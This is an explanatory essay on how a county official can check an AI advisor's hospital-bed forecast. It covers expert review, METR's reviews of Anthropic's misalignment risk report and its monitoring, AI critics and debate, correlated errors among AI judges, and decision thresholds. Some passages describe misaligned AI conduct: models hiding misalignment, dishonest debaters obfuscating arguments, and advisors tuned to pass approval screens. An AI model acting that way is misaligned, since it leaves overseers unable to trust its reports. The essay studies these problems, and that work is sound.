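Each side in a lawsuit picks an expert who will help it win. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. The judge can ask the parties for names or choose someone else. The expert reports their findings to both parties, and either party can question the expert before the trial and cross-examine them during it. In most civil cases, the parties split the expert's fee as the judge directs.

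Judges seldom appoint their own experts. When Cecil and Willging surveyed federal trial judges for *Court-Appointed Experts* (1993), about one in five had ever appointed one, and around half of those had done so only once. Most judges saw some value in the idea but kept it for exceptional cases, because they expected the parties to produce the evidence. Appointing an expert is also difficult in practice, because judges often don't learn that they need one until the trial is close, may not know where to find a neutral one, and may have nobody to bill if one party is poor.

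A neutral expert can also end up making the decision. Judges who had appointed one reported that the outcome almost always matched the expert's advice. The expert may usually have been right, but a judge who can't assess the advice can't tell when it's wrong.

The best-known appointments show how slow the process can be. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was managing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the evidence that implants caused disease. They took about two years to report that the evidence didn't support such a link.

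The official has only weeks, but the question is much smaller. A statistician at a university or the state health department could probably work out in an afternoon whether published studies support dividing the odds by 1.5 for every ten points of vaccination uptake. The statistician's pay shouldn't depend on the answer, and they should write down their reasons so that someone else can check them.

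### Asking what the field believes

In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng (2022) thinks courts should stop trying to judge methods. He argues that *Daubert* requires judges and jurors to make decisions only experts are competent to make, so better training or a better list of factors won't solve the problem. The experiments on judges and jurors support his argument a good deal.

Cheng's alternative starts from the question Goldman asked about novices: how can laypeople make intelligent decisions about subjects they don't understand? Cheng answers that they should follow the community of experts. A jury in the Bendectin case would decide whether the relevant scientists believe that the drug causes birth defects, instead of deciding for itself whether it does. That is a question about people, and Cheng thinks a layperson can answer it from suitable testimony.

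Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) write in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* that this would abolish *Daubert* hearings and judicial gatekeeping and require judges and juries to follow the consensus in their verdicts. They welcome the shift from judging science to identifying what scientists agree on, but, as their title suggests, they give that job to judges. Evans, a sociologist, had earlier proposed keeping a revised hearing, in which the judge would use the consensus to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves.

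Schachtman Law's *Further Thoughts on Cheng’s Consensus Rule* objects that four Supreme Court decisions and a major revision of Rule 702 endorsed gatekeeping. That is a serious obstacle to changing the law, but it doesn't show that gatekeeping works better than deference would.

A more damaging objection is that someone has to choose which community of experts to consult. The Supreme Court warned in *Kumho* that agreement among astrologers doesn't show that astrology is reliable. The firearms examiner who told Judge Rakoff that his error rate was zero could probably have found colleagues to support him, while a statistician would have asked how he knew. The case could depend on which group the court asks, and the court can't use the consensus rule to choose between them without some view about which has the better methods.

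A new AI forecasting method may not yet have a community of experts qualified to judge it. Hospital planners know whether ten winters of data is a normal basis for a forecast. Epidemiologists know roughly how far vaccination reduces admissions, and the people who run forecasting tournaments know how well language models predict events. But probably none of them has a settled opinion on a language model that combines all of this to make a forecast for one county. If hundreds of counties bought the advisor, their purchases could be mistaken for general acceptance, even though most of the county officials would have been relying on one another.

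A field's opinion of AI can also go out of date before its experts reach agreement. Metaculus's best bots had almost caught up with professional forecasters by summer 2026, so experts who agreed in 2025 that AI systems forecast poorly would have given bad advice by repeating this a year later.

The official can still defer to experts on parts of the method. An epidemiologist can say whether most people in the field would accept the size of the vaccination adjustment, which is easier to answer reliably than whether the adjustment is right. The official can also ask where the experts disagree and by how much. If they consider anything from 1.2 to 2 reasonable, where the advisor used 1.5, and the adjustment for early case counts stays the same, the forecast could be anywhere from about 64% to 74%, and the right decision about the lease is probably the same across that range.

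### Independent reviewers

An outside reviewer can spend more time studying the method than an overseer can, and may see material the overseer can't. The reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much outside review can add and what an overseer still has to take on trust.

One section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from the kinds that remain. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

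Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

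An overseer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss METR's reasoning, which is more useful. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it may be higher for a more capable model with the same safeguards. The official should therefore ask a reviewer both whether the 70% bed forecast is about right and whether the advisor's argument establishes it. If a statistician answers yes to the first question and no to the second, the official can use the forecast this winter but shouldn't trust the same method next winter.

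Examples in the internal version of the report led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a reader with perfect judgment would probably have rated the monitoring too highly from the public version alone.

The reviewers also disclosed the limits of their review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company and says its conclusions didn't change.

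Two weeks later METR published a review based on much greater access, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

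But readers didn't share the reviewer's greater access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and state which important evidence it had to leave out. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer might have interpreted it differently, but outsiders can't examine it themselves.

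Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. He points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR discloses that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI labs. It has also acknowledged that an earlier review relied on Anthropic to answer many questions in good faith, and that its practices at the time would not have been adequate against a developer trying to game the process.

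The October review is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, since METR published an unflattering judgment that Anthropic could have blocked. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something much worse. Gyges is right that a reviewer who needs the company's permission is in a different position from a bank supervisor.

If the vendor tells the county that outside experts have reviewed its advisor, the official should ask for the review itself and look for four things:

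- who paid for it, and whether the vendor could change it or stop its publication;
- whether the reviewers tested the advisor or only read the vendor's description of it;
- what they saw that the official can't see, and whether it made them more or less confident; and
- whether they endorsed the method, or only thought that its conclusions were probably right.

### AI systems as critics

An AI critic costs almost nothing and can respond within minutes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained one to find mistakes in computer code. For naturally occurring errors in AI-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

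A critic can be useful even when the company under review made it. Anthropic's risk report includes a review by its own model, Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude wrote that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair, but it had also chosen to commission and publish them, which the vendor of a bed forecast might not do.

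A single critic leaves the official with the problem Levett and Kovera found, since a model that has been asked for objections will nearly always produce some. Debate is meant to deal with this by letting a second model answer them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and a typical experiment works like this:

1. The researchers take a question with two possible answers and assign each answer to an AI debater.
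2. Each debater argues for its answer, often using material that the judge can't see.
3. Each debater reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, chooses an answer.

The hope is that defending a false claim is harder than exposing one. If a debater says that the hospitals overflowed in seven winters, the opponent only has to find one winter in which they didn't. The judge needs to understand only the point on which the debaters finally disagree, not the whole forecast.

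The first results with modern language models were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about long stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Debate raised the share of right answers from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The opposite happened when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win approval, perhaps because that model had no persuasive opponent to answer it.

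Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tried a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Debate was better on every task. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and logic.

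These models are old, and today's would argue and judge much better. The difference between tasks may last longer, because it depends on what the judge can verify. A genuine quotation from a story can settle an argument about the story, but quotations won't help a judge who can't follow a proof work out which debater made the mistake.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues later tested people who already had opinions. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either one AI advisor or two opposing ones. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall compared with a single advisor. The improvement was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5% for skeptics, who had the most to correct.

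A dishonest debater can also make an argument so long and complicated that nobody can find the error in it, even though there must be one. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that a different set of rules lets an honest debater win without much more computing power than its opponent, if the argument isn't too sensitive to small changes in probability. A county official can't easily check whether a forecast meets that condition.

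For the bed forecast, the official could give two models the hospitals' records and have one argue that 70% is too high and the other that it is too low. Each would have to cite a particular record for every factual claim, and the official would check the records for the few claims still in dispute at the end. This should work fairly well for deciding whether the hospitals overflowed in 2019, but probably less well for deciding whether 1.5 is the right vaccination adjustment, because nothing in the records settles that. Unlike a single model asked to give both sides, each debater has to answer an opponent, but the official can still end up judging which one sounds better.

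### How well AI systems judge plans

The official may want another AI system to act as the judge instead. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests how well models can judge research by asking them to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimated that humans would agree with those labels 77% of the time.

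With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 69%, so even the best model may have been little better than chance. Wang (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near 50% and one scored below it. There is no sign here of the rapid improvement that AI systems have made in most other areas. This doesn't prove that the newer models are worse judges, since scores on 92 pairs can easily vary by several points through luck.

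In the same month, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking millions of its proofs automatically. Nobody can automatically check whether one research proposal is better than another, and some of the experts' labels may be wrong. A model could score badly partly because it disagrees with those incorrect labels, though 77% agreement among humans suggests that the labels aren't arbitrary.

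Deciding whether to lease 200 beds or spend the money on temporary nurses is more like choosing between two proposals than checking a proof. An AI judge might do better on hospital decisions than on safety research, but the vendor would have to show that, and a strong record in mathematics wouldn't be enough.

### Why several AI critics can miss the same fault

A second AI system has usually learned from much of the same text as the first. Its developers have probably also trained it in similar ways, such as by rewarding answers that people like, and some models learn from the outputs of others. If most published writing on influenza overstates how much vaccination reduces admissions, the advisor may overstate it too, and the second system will accept the advisor's adjustment for vaccination as reasonable.

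*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often AI models make the same mistakes, using data on more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random from three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the errors of the largest and most accurate models were closely correlated even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled the judges.

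Shared errors limit what extra critics can add. Suppose each critic misses 40% of serious faults. If two critics miss faults independently, together they will miss only 16%. Now suppose shared training makes 30% of faults invisible to every critic, and the rest of each critic's misses are independent. Together, two critics will then miss about 31%, and a hundred will still miss 30%. The official might well feel much safer after a hundred clean reports than after one.

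Choosing a critic from a different company helps a little, but giving the critic different information probably helps more. Another model with the same admissions data couldn't detect that a nursing shortage caused two of the overflows, but a model that reads the hospitals' staffing records could, and so could a ward manager without an AI system.

The official can also test a critic before relying on it. The statistician would take ten forecasting methods they consider sound and add a serious fault to a copy of each, such as counting the vaccination effect twice. The critic would then read each of the twenty in a separate conversation and say whether the official should reject it. If it rejects nine of the faulty copies and eight of the sound ones, its objections are almost no evidence of a fault. If it rejects eight of the faulty copies and two of the sound ones, it is about four times as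 likely to object when a method is faulty, although twenty cases give only a rough figure. The test covers only faults the statistician thought to plant, so it can't measure how often the critic would miss faults that the statistician would also miss.

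## Combining the checks into a decision, with numbers

Any check on an advisor has two pass rates, one for sound advice and one for unsound advice, as the AI critic did in the test with planted faults. With rough values for both, the official can work out how confident to be in advice that passes, and then whether the beds are worth the money.

The bed forecast is sound if a competent statistician who knew everything available in October would put the chance of an overflow within five percentage points of 70%. Soundness doesn't depend on whether the hospitals overflowed, because a quiet winter can follow a good forecast. The pass rates, probabilities and costs for the county below are invented for illustration.

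### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 60 of every 100 forecasts like this one are sound, and that a method screen passes 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Then 48 sound forecasts and 24 unsound ones pass, so about 67% of the 72 that pass are sound.

The same steps work for any figures. Let s be the chance that the advice is sound before the check, a the pass rate for sound advice and b the pass rate for unsound advice. The chance that the advice is sound and passes is s × a, and the chance that it is unsound and passes is (1 − s) × b. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that advice which has passed is sound:

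s / (1 − s) × a / b.

The prior odds are the odds that the advice is sound before the check. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often sound advice passes (at rate a) than unsound advice (at rate b). Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after the check. In the example, 1.5 × 1.33 = 2, and odds of 2 to 1 are a 67% chance that the advice is sound. If the advice fails, the ratio is (1 − a) / (1 − b), here 0.5, and the chance falls to 43%.

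| Check | Sound advice that passes | Unsound advice that passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance sound after a pass, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that can't tell the difference | 80% | 80% | 1 | 60% |
| Screen that helps a little | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 67% |
| Track record | 85% | 30% | 2.83 | 81% |
| Helpful screen and track record, if independent | 68% | 18% | 3.78 | 85% |
| Screen that advisors have learned to pass | 80% | 78% | 1.03 | 61% |

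The first row represents the Florida judges who admitted valid and flawed studies equally often. The last row shows what could happen if vendors train or select advisors for explanations that people approve of. Adding that screen to the track record would leave the chance at about 81%, the same as with the track record alone.

Doctors use the same rule to interpret diagnostic tests. The worked example in *Diagnostic tests performance indices* has a likelihood ratio of 10.3 for a positive result, which would raise a probability of 60% to 94%. None of the invented checks on the advisor has a likelihood ratio close to 10.3.

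The chance that a forecast which passes is sound depends on how many such forecasts were sound to begin with, so it can differ from the track record's 85%. Biedermann, in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, calls this kind of confusion the accuracy fallacy. Suppose a forensic examiner reports matching features 90% of the time when they exist and 5% of the time when they don't. If they exist in about 11% of cases, only 69% of the examiner's reports of a match are right. For the county, if only 30% of such forecasts were sound to begin with, passing both independent checks would raise the chance to 62% instead of 85%.

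### When two checks share a cause of error

The 85% figure is based on the assumption that unsound forecasts with good track records are no more likely than other unsound forecasts to pass the screen. That assumption can fail if the vendor wrote its method after studying the last ten winters, then offered its results on those same winters as the track record. Fitting the method too closely to those winters can make it look good on both checks.

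The table shows how much this matters if sound forecasts pass the screen 80% of the time whatever their track record.

| Unsound forecasts with a good track record that also pass the screen | Chance sound after passing both |
|---|---|
| 60% (independent) | 85% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 100% | 77% |

In the third row the screen adds nothing, because a forecast with a good track record is equally likely to pass whether or not it is sound. Goldman calls an expert who follows another in this way a "non-discriminating reflector". In the last row, passing the screen lowers the chance that the forecast is sound from 81% to 77%, because every unsound forecast with a good record passes while a fifth of the sound ones fail.

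A second check can still be useful when it partly depends on the first, as the second row shows. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's case against counting experts relies on a principle about non-independent opinions that is not true in general. The county needs to know how often the second check catches what the first one missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when one medical test depends positively on another, the second catches fewer of the cases the first missed.

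Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this problem in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had ten AI judges, built from five open-weight models, choose the better of two responses. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21. By the formula that reduced 160 county forecasts to about 24, the ten judges were worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56, which made them worth 1.4 independent judges.

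But the official should choose critics for their accuracy as well as their independence. The majority vote of the three leading models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten weaker judges, counting ties as wrong.

Forecasts seem to have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. This probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprising outcome pushes all the errors in the same direction. Even so, if a second model also gives 70%, the official should raise their confidence only a little.

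### When leasing pays

The chance that the forecast is sound is not the chance that the hospitals will overflow. Nor can the official get the second by multiplying 85% by 70%, because hospitals can overflow when a forecast is unsound. The official needs a fallback, which is the chance they would use if they knew the forecast was unsound. Suppose this is 40%, based on similar counties. The chance of an overflow is then

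0.7 × s + 0.4 × (1 − s).

With s at 60%, this gives a 58% chance of an overflow. With s at 85%, it gives 65.5%. Raising confidence in the forecast by 25 points raises the chance of an overflow by only 7.5 points.

Now suppose leasing the beds costs $5 million and would prevent $8 million of harm if the hospitals overflowed. Without the lease, the county can expect to lose $8 million times the chance of an overflow, so leasing pays when that chance is above 5/8, or 62.5%. Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, which is worth taking whenever the chance of bad weather is above 10%.

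A medical version divides the harm of acting unnecessarily by that harm plus the benefit of acting when necessary. An unnecessary lease wastes $5 million and a necessary one saves a net $3 million, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 3), which is again 62.5%.

Both kinds of mistake can be expensive. US emergency field hospitals cost more than $660 million in spring 2020, and most had treated no patients by early May, according to KPBS's *U.S. Field Hospitals Stand Down, Most Without Treating Any COVID-19 Patients* (2020). *Hospital bed capacity and usage across secondary healthcare providers in England* reports that England's Nightingale hospitals used only 1.23% of their theoretical capacity at their peak. These outcomes alone don't show that building the hospitals was a mistake.

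On the other side, *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* covers 88 US veterans' hospitals. COVID-19 patients in intensive care at times of peak demand had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low, though patients at the peak may also have been sicker. In *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, French, Hulse and colleagues (2021) add a less visible harm, that some people's illnesses got worse after hospitals suspended preventive and elective procedures.

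The official should write these costs down, because people's intuitive thresholds can be far from the ones their own figures imply. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of when clinicians would treat a patient who might have tuberculosis. Most clinicians said they would want the probability of disease to be at least 20% to 50% before treating, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment put the threshold at around 2% to 3%.

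One explanation is that clinicians give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In one of the studies, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the clinicians' intuitive 52.5%. An official who expects more blame for empty beds than for patients turned away may likewise set the bar too high. The calculation can also omit real burdens, such as pressure on a crowded clinic, so a gap doesn't always mean the intuition is wrong.

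### Whether a check could change the decision

The official can first work out whether checking the forecast could change the decision. If the forecast is unsound, the chance of an overflow is 40%, so the county should lease only if the beds would prevent more than $12.5 million of harm. If it is sound, the chance is about 70%, and the threshold falls to about $7.1 million. A check can therefore change the decision only if the harm prevented would be between those two figures.

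At $8 million, the chance of an overflow exceeds 62.5% only if the forecast has more than a 75% chance of being sound. If that chance starts at 60%, passing the helpful screen raises it to 67%, which isn't enough alone, while passing the track-record check raises it to 81%. De Rooij and colleagues describe lower and upper limits on the starting chance for a medical test, outside which the result can't change the treatment. For the track-record check, these limits are about 51% and 93%.

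The official can also calculate how much a check is worth. With no further information, the county should turn down the lease and expect to lose $4.64 million, which is 58% of $8 million. If the track record is good, the chance of an overflow is about 64%, and leasing saves an expected $143,000. There is a 63% chance that the record is good, so asking for it is worth about $90,000. Knowing for certain whether the forecast was sound would be worth $360,000. The screen on its own is worth nothing here, because neither a pass nor a failure would change the decision.

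### An order for the checks

The eight questions come first because the official needs the answers to know which sources to open and which inputs to change. After that, it makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and no expertise. The last two columns show the results of applying each check separately to a forecast with a 60% chance of being sound.

| Check | What it takes | Sound advice that passes | Unsound advice that passes | Chance sound after a pass | After a failure |
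|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the cited sources | An hour | 95% | 80% | 64% | 27% |
| 2. Change the inputs and rerun | An afternoon and a spreadsheet | 90% | 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 3. Check for contradictions | An hour or two of arithmetic | 90% | 75% | 64% | 38% |
| 4. Ask for the track record | Days of waiting, perhaps help with scoring | 85% | 30% | 81% | 24% |
| 5. Pay for an independent review | A fee and perhaps weeks | 90% | 20% | 87% | 16% |

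The first three checks are better at exposing bad forecasts than at confirming good ones. Many unsound forecasts cite real articles, for example, but few sound ones cite articles that don't exist.

Removing contradictions from an AI system's forecasts still doesn't reliably make them more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues found with older models. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this. A language model without special training reconciled the forecasts and removed every contradiction measured, but made the Brier score 4% worse. Adjusting the numbers until they obeyed the rules improved the score by only 3%. The researchers' own method improved it by 9%, although it left some contradictions. It used a model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed that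 reasoning.

The official should request the track record on the first day, since the vendor may take a week to send it. In addition to the Brier scores, it would help to work out how much money each past forecast would have cost or saved a county that acted on it. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) similarly scores forecasts of US hospital admissions around the Omicron wave by how well they would have guided the allocation of resources.

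Paying for a review can be worthwhile even after a good track record. If the review and the track record are independent, the review has about a 23% chance of failing the forecast and saving the county from a lease it shouldn't sign. The review is therefore worth up to about $225,000, far more than a few days of a statistician's time should cost.

If a forecast passed all five checks, multiplying their likelihood ratios would raise the official's confidence in it from 60% to 98%. The official shouldn't believe that figure, because the checks overlap. For instance, the first four could all miss a mistake in the hospitals' records. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes proposals to use the dependence between medical tests to decide their order. An official can do this roughly by choosing a next check that uses different information from the earlier ones.

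### Accepting, rejecting or keeping the choice open

The official can accept the forecast and sign if the chance of an overflow stays above 62.5% for every reasonable set of figures. Passing both the screen and the track-record check gives 65.5%, but only if the starting chance was about 60%. An official who started below 44% would still turn down the lease, so anyone unsure whether to start at 40% or 60% doesn't yet have an answer.

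If the official rejects the forecast, the county returns to the fallback of 40%, and the lease decision then depends on how much harm the beds could prevent. At $8 million of preventable harm, the county would turn down the beds. At $15 million it would lease them, because the break-even probability is 5/15, or 33%, which is below the fallback. Some faults justify correcting the forecast instead of rejecting it. If the advisor copied the data for two winters wrongly, the official can ask it to fix them and then repeat the checks on the new forecast.

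Asking for more information makes sense only if the answer could change the decision, would arrive before the lease is due, and is worth more than it costs.

When the decision is close, a reversible action may be better than any further check. Suppose the supplier will hold the 200 beds until mid-December for a fee. By then, early cases will have changed the chance of an overflow from 58% to either 90% or 26%, with equal probability. The county would lease the beds in the first case, at a cost of $5 million, and decline them in the second, with an expected loss of $2.08 million. The average is $3.54 million before the fee, compared with $4.64 million for turning down the beds in October.

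Holding the beds would therefore be worth a fee of up to $1.1 million, about three times the value of knowing for certain whether the forecast was sound. If the December figures moved the chance only to 70% or 46%, holding them would be worth $300,000. It would be worth less still if the hospitals might fill up before mid-December, so the official should also ask the supplier about an earlier date.
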